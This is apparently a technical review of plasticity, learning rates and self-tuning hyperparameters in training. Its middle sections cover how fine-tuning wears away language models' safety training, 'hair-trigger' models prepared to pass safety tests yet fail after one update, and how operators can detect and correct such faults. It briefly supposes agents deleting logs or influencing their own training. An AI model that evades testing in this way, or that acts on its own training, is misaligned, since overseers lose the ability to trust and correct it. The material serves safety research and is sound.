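The penalty discourages change but doesn't forbid it. Under this objective, the best policy's odds between any two actions are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(reward difference ÷ coefficient). Suppose the reference takes some action 1% of the time, and the action earns 1 more than the alternative. With a coefficient of 1, the best policy takes it 2.7% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. The operator therefore needs to know the scale of the rewards to predict how much the penalty will limit change. The penalty also applies only to situations that come up in training. If the operator periodically replaces the reference with a newer copy of the model, the penalty limits only the drift since the last replacement.

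Reinforcement learning keeps a model fairly close to its original behaviour even without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and their models still forgot less than models trained to the same skill by imitating supplied answers. They attribute this to on-policy training, which reinforces answers the model was already somewhat likely to give. In the small classifier, they could calculate which correct answers were closest to the original model's behaviour, and imitating those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

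An agent's behaviour can still change a lot when most of its weights are frozen. A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced this addition to just 13 trained parameters, or 26 bytes. Training them with reinforcement learning brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On harder maths tests, they kept 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. Similarly, when Schaul and colleagues froze part of an Atari agent's network, churn hardly changed. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear learner.

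If the original weights stay frozen, the operator can remove the adapter and recover the original model exactly, however much the adapter changed the model's behaviour.

### Why the effective rate differs from the setting

A learning rate can stay constant on paper while its effect shrinks. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling all the weights before such a layer leaves its output unchanged, so only the direction of the weights matters, and it takes a larger push to turn a long arrow than a short one. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, define the effective learning rate accordingly:

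plain gradient descent: effective rate = learning rate ÷ (length of weights)²

Adam and similar methods: effective rate = learning rate ÷ length of weights

Weights tend to grow during training. If the norm of the weight vector rises from 10 to 40, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter of its original value under Adam and to a sixteenth under plain gradient descent. If an operator using Adam then doubles the learning rate, the effective rate is still only half its original value.

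Lyle and colleagues showed the problem by training a network on images with random labels, then changing the labels 500 times. The weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network learned later sets of labels less well. When the researchers scaled the weights back to their original length after each change, which didn't affect the network's outputs, the network kept learning as well as a new one.

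Their method, Normalize-and-Project, adds normalisation layers and regularly rescales the weights so that the learning rate operators set is the one that actually applies. This gives operators more accurate control, but it also showed that Atari researchers had unknowingly been relying on the hidden decline in the learning rate. Agents with a supposedly constant rate often performed worse without that decline. Lyle and colleagues replaced it with an explicit schedule that lowered the rate from 0.0000625 to 0.000001, a roughly sixtyfold cut based on how much the weights typically grew. With this schedule, the agents outperformed the standard ones across 57 games.

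In networks without normalisation, growing weights tend instead to make gradients larger and training unstable. Stability depends largely on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. For example, if the loss for a single weight w is ½ × curvature × w², the best value of w is zero. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each update moves w 10% closer to zero. At a curvature of 25, each update overshoots zero and leaves w 50% further away than before. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that larger weights tend to come with higher curvature. It also reports that the weights in different layers often grow at different speeds, so the same learning rate can be too high for one layer and too low for another.

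Inactive units are a third reason. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every example, its gradient is normally zero too, so a higher learning rate doesn't help. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, also links such units to growing weights. However, Lyle and colleagues show that a normalisation layer placed just before the units lets a little gradient through, which Adam's rescaling can amplify enough to revive them.

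### The experiments of 2024

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that networks can stop learning, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 images for 250 passes, then tested it on 200 new ones. The next task used a different pair, and the network kept its weights from the previous task, except those in its output layer. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so falling scores meant that the network was losing its ability to learn.

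*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Accuracy declined at every learning rate tested. A rate of 0.01 gave the best results on the first two tasks but ended below the linear network. At rates of 0.001 and 0.0001, accuracy rose at first, then fell to slightly above the linear network's.

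Restarting the learning rate schedule didn't prevent the loss either. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. The learning rate returned to 0.1 at each stage, but after 40 kinds the network began to do worse than one trained from scratch on the same images. By the end, it was 5% less accurate.

The third experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. With standard PPO, performance kept getting worse as the researchers changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. When the friction stayed constant, the robot improved for about 3 million steps but then got worse, and by 20 million it was failing in every episode. Presumably its own changing behaviour produced enough new data to damage its ability to learn.

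In all these experiments, many units became inactive or redundant. Keeping the weights small often helped, though in the walking task it made them too small for the robot to keep to a good way of walking. Adam, normalisation and dropout (another common training technique) made the loss of plasticity worse. The hidden decline in the effective rate is a likely explanation for normalisation's effect. All the networks were small by current standards, because Dohare and colleagues could not afford a systematic study of large language models.

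### Restoring plasticity

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least useful units. It scores each unit by multiplying the recent size of its output by the total strength of its outgoing connections. The lowest-scoring unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. The algorithm then leaves it in place for a set number of updates, such as 1,000, to give it time to become useful. With 512 units in a layer and a replacement rate of 0.00001 per update, the algorithm replaces about one unit every 200 updates. This removed the loss of plasticity in the growing image task, and in the walking task the robot kept improving throughout. The replacement rate is therefore a second plasticity setting, and an operator could easily overlook it.

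A more drastic option is to reset whole layers. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, point out that this abruptly changes an agent's predictions. Performance drops for a while and the agent explores more, which an operator may not want if mistakes are costly. Their alternative freezes the last layers, called the head, and adds two identical copies of a new, random head:

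output = old head (frozen) + new head (trainable) − copy of new head (frozen)

At first the two new heads cancel out, so behaviour stays the same. As the trainable head learns, it adds corrections to the old output.

Adding the new head also tests whether an agent has lost plasticity, because the operator can compare copies of the agent with and without it. In the Atari game Phoenix, the new head doubled the final score of an agent that had stopped improving. In Assault, it made no difference to another agent that had stopped improving. That agent needed to discover an action that had been irrelevant earlier in the game, so its problem was exploration, and raising the learning rate would have been the wrong response.

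Raising the rate can work in other cases if it raises the effective rate. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, trained a small network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network soon memorised the training examples but failed on new ones. Even after several hundred thousand updates at a low rate, raising the rate to 0.01 made it learn the general rule, while raising it to 0.001 did not. In an image task, networks that first trained on only 10% or 50% of the data ended up as accurate as those trained on all the data from the start. This result depended on keeping the weights from growing, because otherwise updates of a similar size changed the network's internal features much less.

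In the Atari experiments, agents recovered faster from a raised learning rate than from a reset, but high rates made some of them unstable when they made more updates per unit of experience. Raising and lowering the rate repeatedly during only the first 40 million frames, then holding it constant, worked much better. Lyle and colleagues also tested a program that automatically raises the rate when it detects a sudden change in the loss. With such a program, incoming data can make the agent more plastic without any decision by the operator.

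Plasticity also depends on how suddenly the data change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) gave images of digits random labels and replaced the labels for each new task. When they replaced them all at once, a standard network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. They argue that after a small change the best weights are still close to the current ones, whereas a sudden change can leave the network stuck in a poor solution. They suggest that earlier tests may have exaggerated the loss of plasticity under realistic conditions. But Dohare and colleagues' walking robot is a reason for caution, since it failed on a floor that never changed.

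The other remedies Liu and Mou tested worked for some networks and not others. A penalty on large weights kept an 18-layer image network trainable but failed on a simpler image network and on a small language model. Shrinking the weights and adding noise worked well for the language model but was inconsistent on images. An operator therefore can't assume that a method that preserved plasticity in one system will do so in a new one.

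### Predicting plasticity and measuring it

The learning rate alone is a poor guide to how plastic an agent is. A rate of zero is the exception because it stops the weights from changing, though an agent with a memory can still adapt. At any other rate, an operator who knows the optimiser can calculate the most the weights could move, but not how much behaviour will change or whether the agent will learn what it should.

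Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, looked for a better way to predict plasticity. They define it as the share of the remaining loss that a network removes in a given number of updates on a particular task. If 100 updates reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, plasticity is 25%. They saved copies of small networks throughout long training runs and measured how well each copy could learn new tasks. Plasticity first rose and then declined, even though the learning rate was constant within each run.

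The researchers also proposed a cheaper estimate, called optimisation readiness, that needs no further training:

readiness = (gradient length² ÷ loss) × gradient length² ÷ (gradient length² + noise)

The first factor is large if the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 if different batches of data give similar gradients, and close to 0 if the gradients mostly differ. With a squared gradient length of 4, a loss of 2 and noise of 12, readiness is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The table shows how often readiness and three older measures correctly identified which of two saved networks would learn more, compared with 50% for guessing.

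| Measure | Number prediction, 1 update | Number prediction, 100 updates | Scrambled digits, 1 update | Scrambled digits, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| Variety of internal features (effective rank) | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Variety of curvature directions (Hessian rank) | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |

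On the scrambled digits, the share of active units predicted worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues also construct a network that has highly varied internal features but can't learn a certain task at any learning rate, because its gradient is exactly zero. A new network with random weights would very probably learn the same task. Effective rank doesn't detect this problem because it doesn't depend on the answers the network has to learn. Readiness takes those answers into account, but so far the evidence for it comes only from small networks in supervised learning.

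An operator can test a copy of the agent instead of relying on any estimate. The operator trains the copy for, say, 100 updates on a correction the agent might need, and records how much the loss falls. The operator then compares the copy's action probabilities with the original's on a fixed set of unrelated situations to see what else the training changed. The test takes 100 updates, and the operator has to repeat it as the agent learns, because the network may lose its ability to absorb the correction.

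## Protecting trained behaviour while keeping it correctable

An operator who has tested and approved an agent's behaviour wants later training to preserve it, but also wants training to change it quickly if it turns out to be wrong. A low learning rate protects the behaviour but slows the correction. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action 99% of the time in some situation, and each update can shift the gap between the scores of its two possible actions by at most 0.01. Reducing the harmful action to 1% then takes at least 920 updates. At a tenth of the learning rate, the minimum is about 9,200, and the agent keeps doing harm in the meantime unless the operator takes it out of service.

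The operator could keep the rate low and raise it only for corrections. But the higher rate also makes those updates more likely to disturb everything else the agent has learned.

### How further training wears away safety behaviour

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Other people then often fine-tune these models, training them further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, call fine-tuning a routine procedure for ordinary users and note that it can remove a model's safety features. This can happen even if every example is harmless.

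Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, challenge the belief that such damage is inevitable. They fine-tuned Llama models on harmless collections of instructions and gave them prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per update) and number of updates, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the models less useful. They blame the original damage on poor settings. They also propose keeping a moving average of the weights:

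new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest weights

If β is 0.99, for example, a sudden jump in the weights at first moves the average by only 1% of the jump. This reduces the effect of a bad batch, but it also delays a correction.

In contrast, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while gaining a new capability. The two papers are compatible, because a limit can exist even if most projects are well short of it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that operators can often gain a lot of safety before they lose any performance.

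Gentler training settings don't always reduce harm, though. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) studied harmless fine-tuning examples that do unusual damage to safety. Harmfulness rose at learning rates above 0.00005 and then levelled off. But it peaked at 50 to 100 examples and fell with larger sets, and it was highest at batch sizes of 10 to 20.

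The number of updates can have a similarly uneven effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes and then fell, so an operator who stops early to limit the change might stop when the model is most harmful. The outcome also depended on the model. After training on maths problems, harmful responses fell from 27% to 8% in a 4-billion-parameter model but rose from 9% to 11% in a 1-billion-parameter model.

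Some of the apparent damage comes from how researchers measure it. Models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard, an automated safety judge, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This helped raise one model's measured harmfulness from 27% to 49%. Another model became safer on one set of requests and less safe on another. Kim and colleagues' figures come from keyword matching, which is also crude, so the size of the improvement they report is less certain than its direction.

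### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation for why safety training wears away so easily. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and then from a much smaller set of examples of approved behaviour. Ji and colleagues argue that further training disturbs what the model learned from the small dataset far more than what it learned from the large one:

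change in fit to safety data ÷ change in fit to pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of safety data

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the fit to the safety data changes roughly 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. This effect, called elasticity, is like two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. The derivation's main stated limitation is that it assumes the data follow a particular statistical distribution.

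They tested the idea in two ways. In one experiment, they saved three checkpoints (copies of the weights) during fine-tuning and collected each one's answers to new prompts. They then trained later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers, and earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers. The first direction gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, for example 0.159 against 0.202, though some differences were tiny. This is fairly weak evidence because the two directions used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict.

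Ji and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than those with less safety training. The decline later slowed, as expected if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour. Larger models and those with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. Adding more safety examples may therefore protect a model less than an operator expects. However, the experiment deliberately reversed the safety training, so it doesn't show how much harmless fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour.

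Elasticity would also make corrections fragile. A correction usually involves even less data than the original safety training, so later training could undo it sooner. The operator may need to repeat the correction in later rounds, or at least check that it has lasted.

### Leaving out the examples that pull hardest

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the individual examples responsible for the damage. They measured how large a gradient each of 15,000 harmless instructions produced in a safety-trained model, then fine-tuned copies of the model on 3,000 examples each. The table shows how often the copies gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

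| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradients closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Training on examples with large gradients also moved the models closer to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. The Qwen model's KL divergence from its pretrained version was 0.14 after training on these examples and 0.18 after training on examples with moderate gradients.

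The examples with the largest gradients mostly came from tasks with short answers, averaging about 12 tokens, compared with 55 for the moderate group. Models with safety training tend to reply at length, so a very short target answer requires a large change. Bach and colleagues used Llama Guard as their judge, and it may have misclassified some short, meaningless replies as harmful, which casts some doubt on the table. Such errors wouldn't explain the shift towards the pretrained model, though.

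Bach and colleagues used this finding to build a filter that keeps only the 20% of each batch closest to the median gradient. They fine-tuned models on four tasks in a row and compared the filter with other ways of limiting change. The figures are averages over the stages of training.

| Method | Harmful answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful answers, Llama-3.1-8B | Task score, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
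| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 59.1 |
| Stricter gradient clipping | 31.2% | not reported | 59.4 |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 61.0 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 59.5 |
| Separate weight directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 55.7 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 58.9 |
| Moderate-gradient filter | 10.2% | 18.3% | 60.9 |

The filter gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in both models but increased training time by about 50%. Harmfulness still varied a lot between stages, especially in the Llama model. Because clipping did poorly, Bach and colleagues also conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradients. Their experiment can't settle this, because they used a variant of Adam, which cancels much of the effect of clipping. Lowering the learning rate would have been a better test.

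The filter can seriously hinder an operator who needs to correct a model. A correction is an example the model currently gets badly wrong, so it will often produce a large gradient. The filter would then discard the correction along with the examples that damage safety. The operator would have to exempt corrections from the filter and check their side effects separately.

### One update after a clean test

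A model can pass every safety test and still fail after a single update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prepared models to have this weakness, then updated them once on 32 ordinary instructions. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 9%. In a separate test of honesty, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it had begun to give false answers. The same update hardly affected models that had not been prepared this way.

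The Llama model failed at all ten step sizes tested between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the failure didn't depend on a precise step size. After 200 updates on ordinary instructions, the model still gave safe responses to less than a third of the requests. The type of data did matter, since a single update on maths problems left 92% of responses safe.

At a step size of 0.00001, Bakman and colleagues couldn't produce a model that passed the tests beforehand and got noticeably worse after the update. This is mildly encouraging for operators who use low learning rates, but ten updates at that rate can move the weights as far as one at 0.0001, so a lower rate may only delay the failure. Bakman and colleagues also prove, under mild mathematical conditions, that at any step size above zero, no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee its behaviour after the next update.

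They don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. But their results mean that a model still needs testing after an update, even if the learning rate was small. The first few updates need particular care even in normal fine-tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a method that restricts changes to a model's behaviour but has almost no effect at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers therefore raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, so that the model doesn't lose its safety training before the restriction takes effect.

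### Correction by retraining

Retraining works only if the correction produces a usable gradient and the learning rate is high enough to change the behaviour in a reasonable time. A network that has lost plasticity may fail to learn the new behaviour, however good the correction is. The new behaviour also has to generalise beyond the training examples, which a higher learning rate doesn't ensure.

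A saved copy of a safe model can reduce the number of safety examples needed in retraining. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixes safety examples into fine-tuning and trains the model to match the probabilities that a safe reference model gives to every possible next token. With 20 examples, this produced a harmfulness score of 3.5, compared with 31.5 when the model only imitated the written answers. Imitation needed at least 100 examples to get a comparable result. The probabilities contain more information than a single answer, so the model can learn more from each example. Giving safety a very large weight had little benefit, since performance on the main task kept falling after the safety gains had nearly stopped.

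Restoring lost safety behaviour may also be easier than teaching new behaviour. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* suggests that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. If so, retraining can build on what remains. An operator who discovers that the approved behaviour was wrong from the start has no earlier safe behaviour to build on and no safe earlier version to copy.

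### Correction by restoring a checkpoint

Restoring an earlier checkpoint requires no plasticity, because the operator replaces the weights instead of training them. It can substitute for retraining if the fault appeared after the checkpoint was saved and the operator can accept losing what the agent has learned since.

The operator first has to find out when the fault appeared. They can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints. This assumes that the fault persists once it appears. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, harmfulness rose and then fell within a single run, so this search could miss the worst period.

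Rolling back also removes good changes, including earlier corrections. Suppose an operator fixes a privacy leak in week 5, and in week 6 the agent starts deleting logs. Restoring the version from week 4 stops the deletions but brings back the leak. If the operator then resumes training on the same data with the same settings, the deletions may return too. Restoring the weights doesn't recover the deleted logs or clear any notes the agent has stored elsewhere. An earlier version that passed its tests may still have the kind of hidden weakness Bakman and colleagues demonstrated.

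A partial rollback may save some of the useful learning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, combine a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The simplest way to do this is a weighted average:

merged weights = 0.3 × old weights + 0.7 × new weights

This keeps 70% of the change in the weights, but not necessarily 70% of the change in behaviour. The merged model might keep the fault and lose the new skill, so the operator has to test it like any other new model.

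### Choosing how to protect a model

Slowing down learning is the easiest protection, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that operators should at least try better settings before they add anything more complicated. But slower learning delays harmful and helpful changes alike. Choosing the training data is more selective and still lets the model learn quickly when it needs a correction. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* applies this selection within a single answer, using a safety model to score the answer as it unfolds, then reinforcing the safe parts and suppressing the unsafe ones. Data selection still depends on recognising which data will do damage, which is difficult because even harmless instructions can weaken safety.

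Another approach is to protect the weights responsible for safety and train the rest. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after its original safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. If a later update points too far away from these directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results with it. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was fine-tuned on maths, the most accurate SafeLoRA version gave harmful responses 3.2% of the time, compared with 6.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, and lost less than one point of accuracy. The safest version gave harmful responses 2.5% of the time but lost 19 points of accuracy. In a Qwen model trained on science questions, SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy worse.

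Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights. *AsFT* reports that changes along the direction of the original safety training preserve safety, while changes at right angles to it quickly damage safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* disputes that such directions can be isolated. *Safety Anchor* adds that large models have so much redundancy that training on harmful data can bypass the protected parts. Even if the protection works, it also preserves any mistakes in the approved behaviour, so the operator needs to be able to remove the protection.

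Testing each update before adopting it avoids much of the conflict between protection and correction. The operator trains a copy at whatever rate the task needs, leaving the working model unchanged, and replaces the working model only if the copy passes its tests. Developers already do something similar when they release models in separate versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a safety evaluation of a model released this way is valid only until the next update.

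The tests can still miss rare failures. If an updated model responds harmfully to one request in 1,000, a test with 1,840 requests has about a 16% chance of missing this. Small changes can also add up. An operator who accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful responses by no more than half a percentage point could accept a rise of ten points over 20 updates. To prevent this, the operator should compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version.

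A model's safety can also fail abruptly as its weights change. Bach and colleagues describe earlier work in which small random changes left safety intact up to a certain distance from the original weights, beyond which it collapsed. Operators can estimate how close a model is to that threshold by changing the weights of copies in many random directions and testing them. But random changes may miss the direction that makes the model unsafe, so the operator still has to test the actual update.

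Testing each update separately is hard when updates are frequent. At one second per request, a test with 1,840 requests takes about half an hour. If an agent produces a new update every minute, the operator has to collect about 30 of them and test them together. If that test fails, the operator has to reject all 30 or take more time to find the harmful one, and any urgent correction among them has to wait.

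## Algorithms that tune their own exploration and learning rates

An operator who wants to slow an agent's learning, or speed it up to make a correction, has to know which hyperparameter to change. In many training programs, an outer loop also changes that hyperparameter during the run.

There is a good case for letting algorithms tune their own settings, because people often choose poor values. The published version of IMPALA, a standard agent for Atari games, used a discount factor of 0.99. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) reports that changing only that number, by hand, to 0.995 raised the agent's median score over 57 games from 144% of human performance to 212%.

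Good values also change as the agent improves. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) let an algorithm adjust several settings throughout training, then trained other agents with its final settings. Those agents did worse, so much of the benefit had come from changing the settings at the right times.

### Holding entropy at a target

Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm often used for robots, trains an agent on reward plus an entropy bonus. Its first version had a fixed entropy coefficient, which people had to choose again for every task because the right value depends on the size of the rewards. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, let the operator choose a level of entropy instead, and an algorithm finds the coefficient that produces it:

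new coefficient = old coefficient − step size × (current entropy − target entropy)

The coefficient can't go below zero. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target to −1 for each dimension of the action, so a simulated robot with six controlled joints has a target of −6. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, because an even spread over an interval of width 1 has zero entropy and a narrower spread has less. If a joint's commands run from −1 to 1, a target of −1 allows about as much randomness as an even spread over 18% of that range.

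Suppose the entropy is −8, the target is −6, the coefficient is 0.2 and the step size is 0.0003. The entropy is 2 below its target, so the coefficient rises by 0.0006 to 0.2006. With Adam, the optimiser that Haarnoja and colleagues used, the first step would be 0.0003 whatever the size of the gap. If the entropy stayed too low for 1,000 updates, Adam would raise the coefficient to about 0.5.

Overwriting the coefficient therefore has little lasting effect. If the operator cuts it from 0.2 to 0.1 and entropy stays below the target, the rule restores the old value in about 333 updates. The operator has to change the target instead, which Murphy lists as a hyperparameter.

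The target sets a minimum entropy but no maximum. When entropy is above the target, the rule lowers the coefficient on the entropy bonus, but once the coefficient reaches zero, only the reward can make the agent less random. The target also applies to an average over situations. An agent with an entropy of −10 in half of them and −2 in the other half meets a target of −6, even if all the dangerous situations are in the second half, where it acts more randomly. Haarnoja and colleagues deliberately allowed this variation so that the agent can explore where the best action is uncertain and act predictably where it is clear.

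In simulation, the automatic version worked about as well as coefficients the researchers had tuned for each task. They also used Soft Actor-Critic to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 400 attempts. To prevent falls, they had to separately add penalties for tilting too far and for extending the front legs under the body, and someone had to reset the robot when it fell.

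The adaptive entropy bonus that He and colleagues used for language models is a simpler version of the same idea.

### Learning a setting from its effect on the agent

An entropy target still requires a person to know how much randomness is useful. Meta-gradient methods instead ask how a small change in a setting would have affected the agent's later performance. They alternate between two updates:

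new weights = old weights + update(experience, old weights, settings)

new settings = old settings + meta step size × slope of the outer score

The outer score measures how well the new weights do on fresh experience. Its slope with respect to the settings is the product of how much the settings changed the weights and how much a change in the weights affects the score.

The easiest example is an algorithm that tunes the learning rate for a single weight. The weight's best value is zero and the loss is half its square, so the gradient equals the weight. The weight starts at 10, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 9. The gradients before and after the step, 10 and 9, have the same sign, so a larger step would have helped. The slope is 10 × 9 = 90, and with a meta step size of 0.0001, the learning rate rises by 0.009 to 0.109. If the learning rate had been 1.5, the weight would have overshot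 to −5. The slope would have been 10 × (−5) = −50, and the learning rate would have fallen to 1.495.

Xu and colleagues used an outer loop to adjust the discount factor and λ, which determines how far the agent relies on observed rewards instead of its own predictions. The operator still had to choose the learning rate, the entropy coefficient and a discount factor for the outer score. The table shows median scores over 57 Atari games, as a percentage of human performance, when games began from positions that human players had reached.

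| Settings adjusted by the outer loop | Operator's discount 0.99 | Operator's discount 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 144% | 212% |
| λ | 157% | 214% |
| Discount | 233% | 268% |
| Discount and λ | 222% | 293% |

Tuning the discount helped a great deal, but the operator's choice still changed the score by 35 to 71 points in the last two rows. Tuning λ alone hardly helped, and in a second test, which began each game with a random number of idle moves, it lowered the scores slightly.

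Zahavy and colleagues extended the method to the entropy coefficient and the weights on the other parts of the loss. Their agent has a main policy and two auxiliary ones, which help the network learn useful features. Each policy has its own settings. With six settings per policy, the agent's median Atari score was 364%, up from 243% for their version of IMPALA. A variant with seven per policy, or 21 in all, scored 353%.

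The researchers also limited each tuned weight. The entropy coefficient, for example, is 0.01 multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that the outer loop adjusts, so the outer loop can reduce the coefficient to almost nothing but can never raise it above 0.01. The number starts at 0.99. The researchers tuned the optimiser's learning rate themselves, and did so again when they moved from Atari to simulated robots.

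In *Meta-SAC*, Wang and Ni (2020) object that an entropy target just replaces one number people must tune with another. They removed the target from Soft Actor-Critic and used meta-gradients to adjust the entropy coefficient, aiming to maximize the estimated value of the action the agent would take at the start of an episode if it did not explore. The final reward was 10% higher than with other methods on a difficult simulated humanoid task, and about the same as with an entropy target on three easier tasks.

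The coefficient fell almost to zero late in training. This suits a task that stays the same, since the agent has little left to discover. But without the target, the operator no longer has a number that guarantees continued exploration, which could matter if the environment later changes.

### Selection among agents and policies

Population-based training needs no gradients with respect to the settings. It trains many agents in parallel, each with its own weights and settings, and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. In Jaderberg and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, it worked as follows:

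1. Between 10 and 80 agents train separately, starting from randomly chosen settings.
2. After 1 to 10 million steps, the algorithm compares their average scores over the last ten episodes.
3. In one version, an agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

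A learning rate of 0.001 would become 0.0008 or 0.0012. If the higher rate produces better agents, more of the population will eventually copy it.

Compared with the same number of agents on fixed random settings, this raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance in a set of 3D environments and from 147% to 181% in four Atari games. In StarCraft II, where the algorithm adjusted only the learning rate, the score rose only from 36% to 39%. Some of the improvement came from copying weights, which spreads one agent's lucky discoveries to the rest.

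Small choices in such an algorithm can bias the settings. An increase multiplies a setting by 1.2 and a decrease multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves it at 96% of its original value, and 25 of each leave it at 36%. The setting therefore tends to drift downwards even if it has no effect on the score. An operator who saw the learning rate fall this way might wrongly conclude that lower rates had worked better. Keeping some agents and discarding others may also give the agents a reason to influence their own training.

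Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, applied selection within a single agent. Agent57 receives the game's reward plus a bonus for reaching situations that are new to it:

total reward = game reward + novelty weight × novelty bonus

Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with a different novelty weight and discount factor. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm (a simple method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs) picks one. It favours policies that have recently earned high game scores and those it has tried little. An earlier agent had practised all its policies equally, although some games need much more exploration than others. Agent57 was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which builds on Agent57, describes the effect as a curriculum, since the choice of policies changes as training progresses.

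Badia and colleagues call the novelty weight the "exploration rate", but Agent57 also takes random actions with probability epsilon. The operator, not the bandit, sets epsilon, with a separate value for each of the parallel copies that collect experience.

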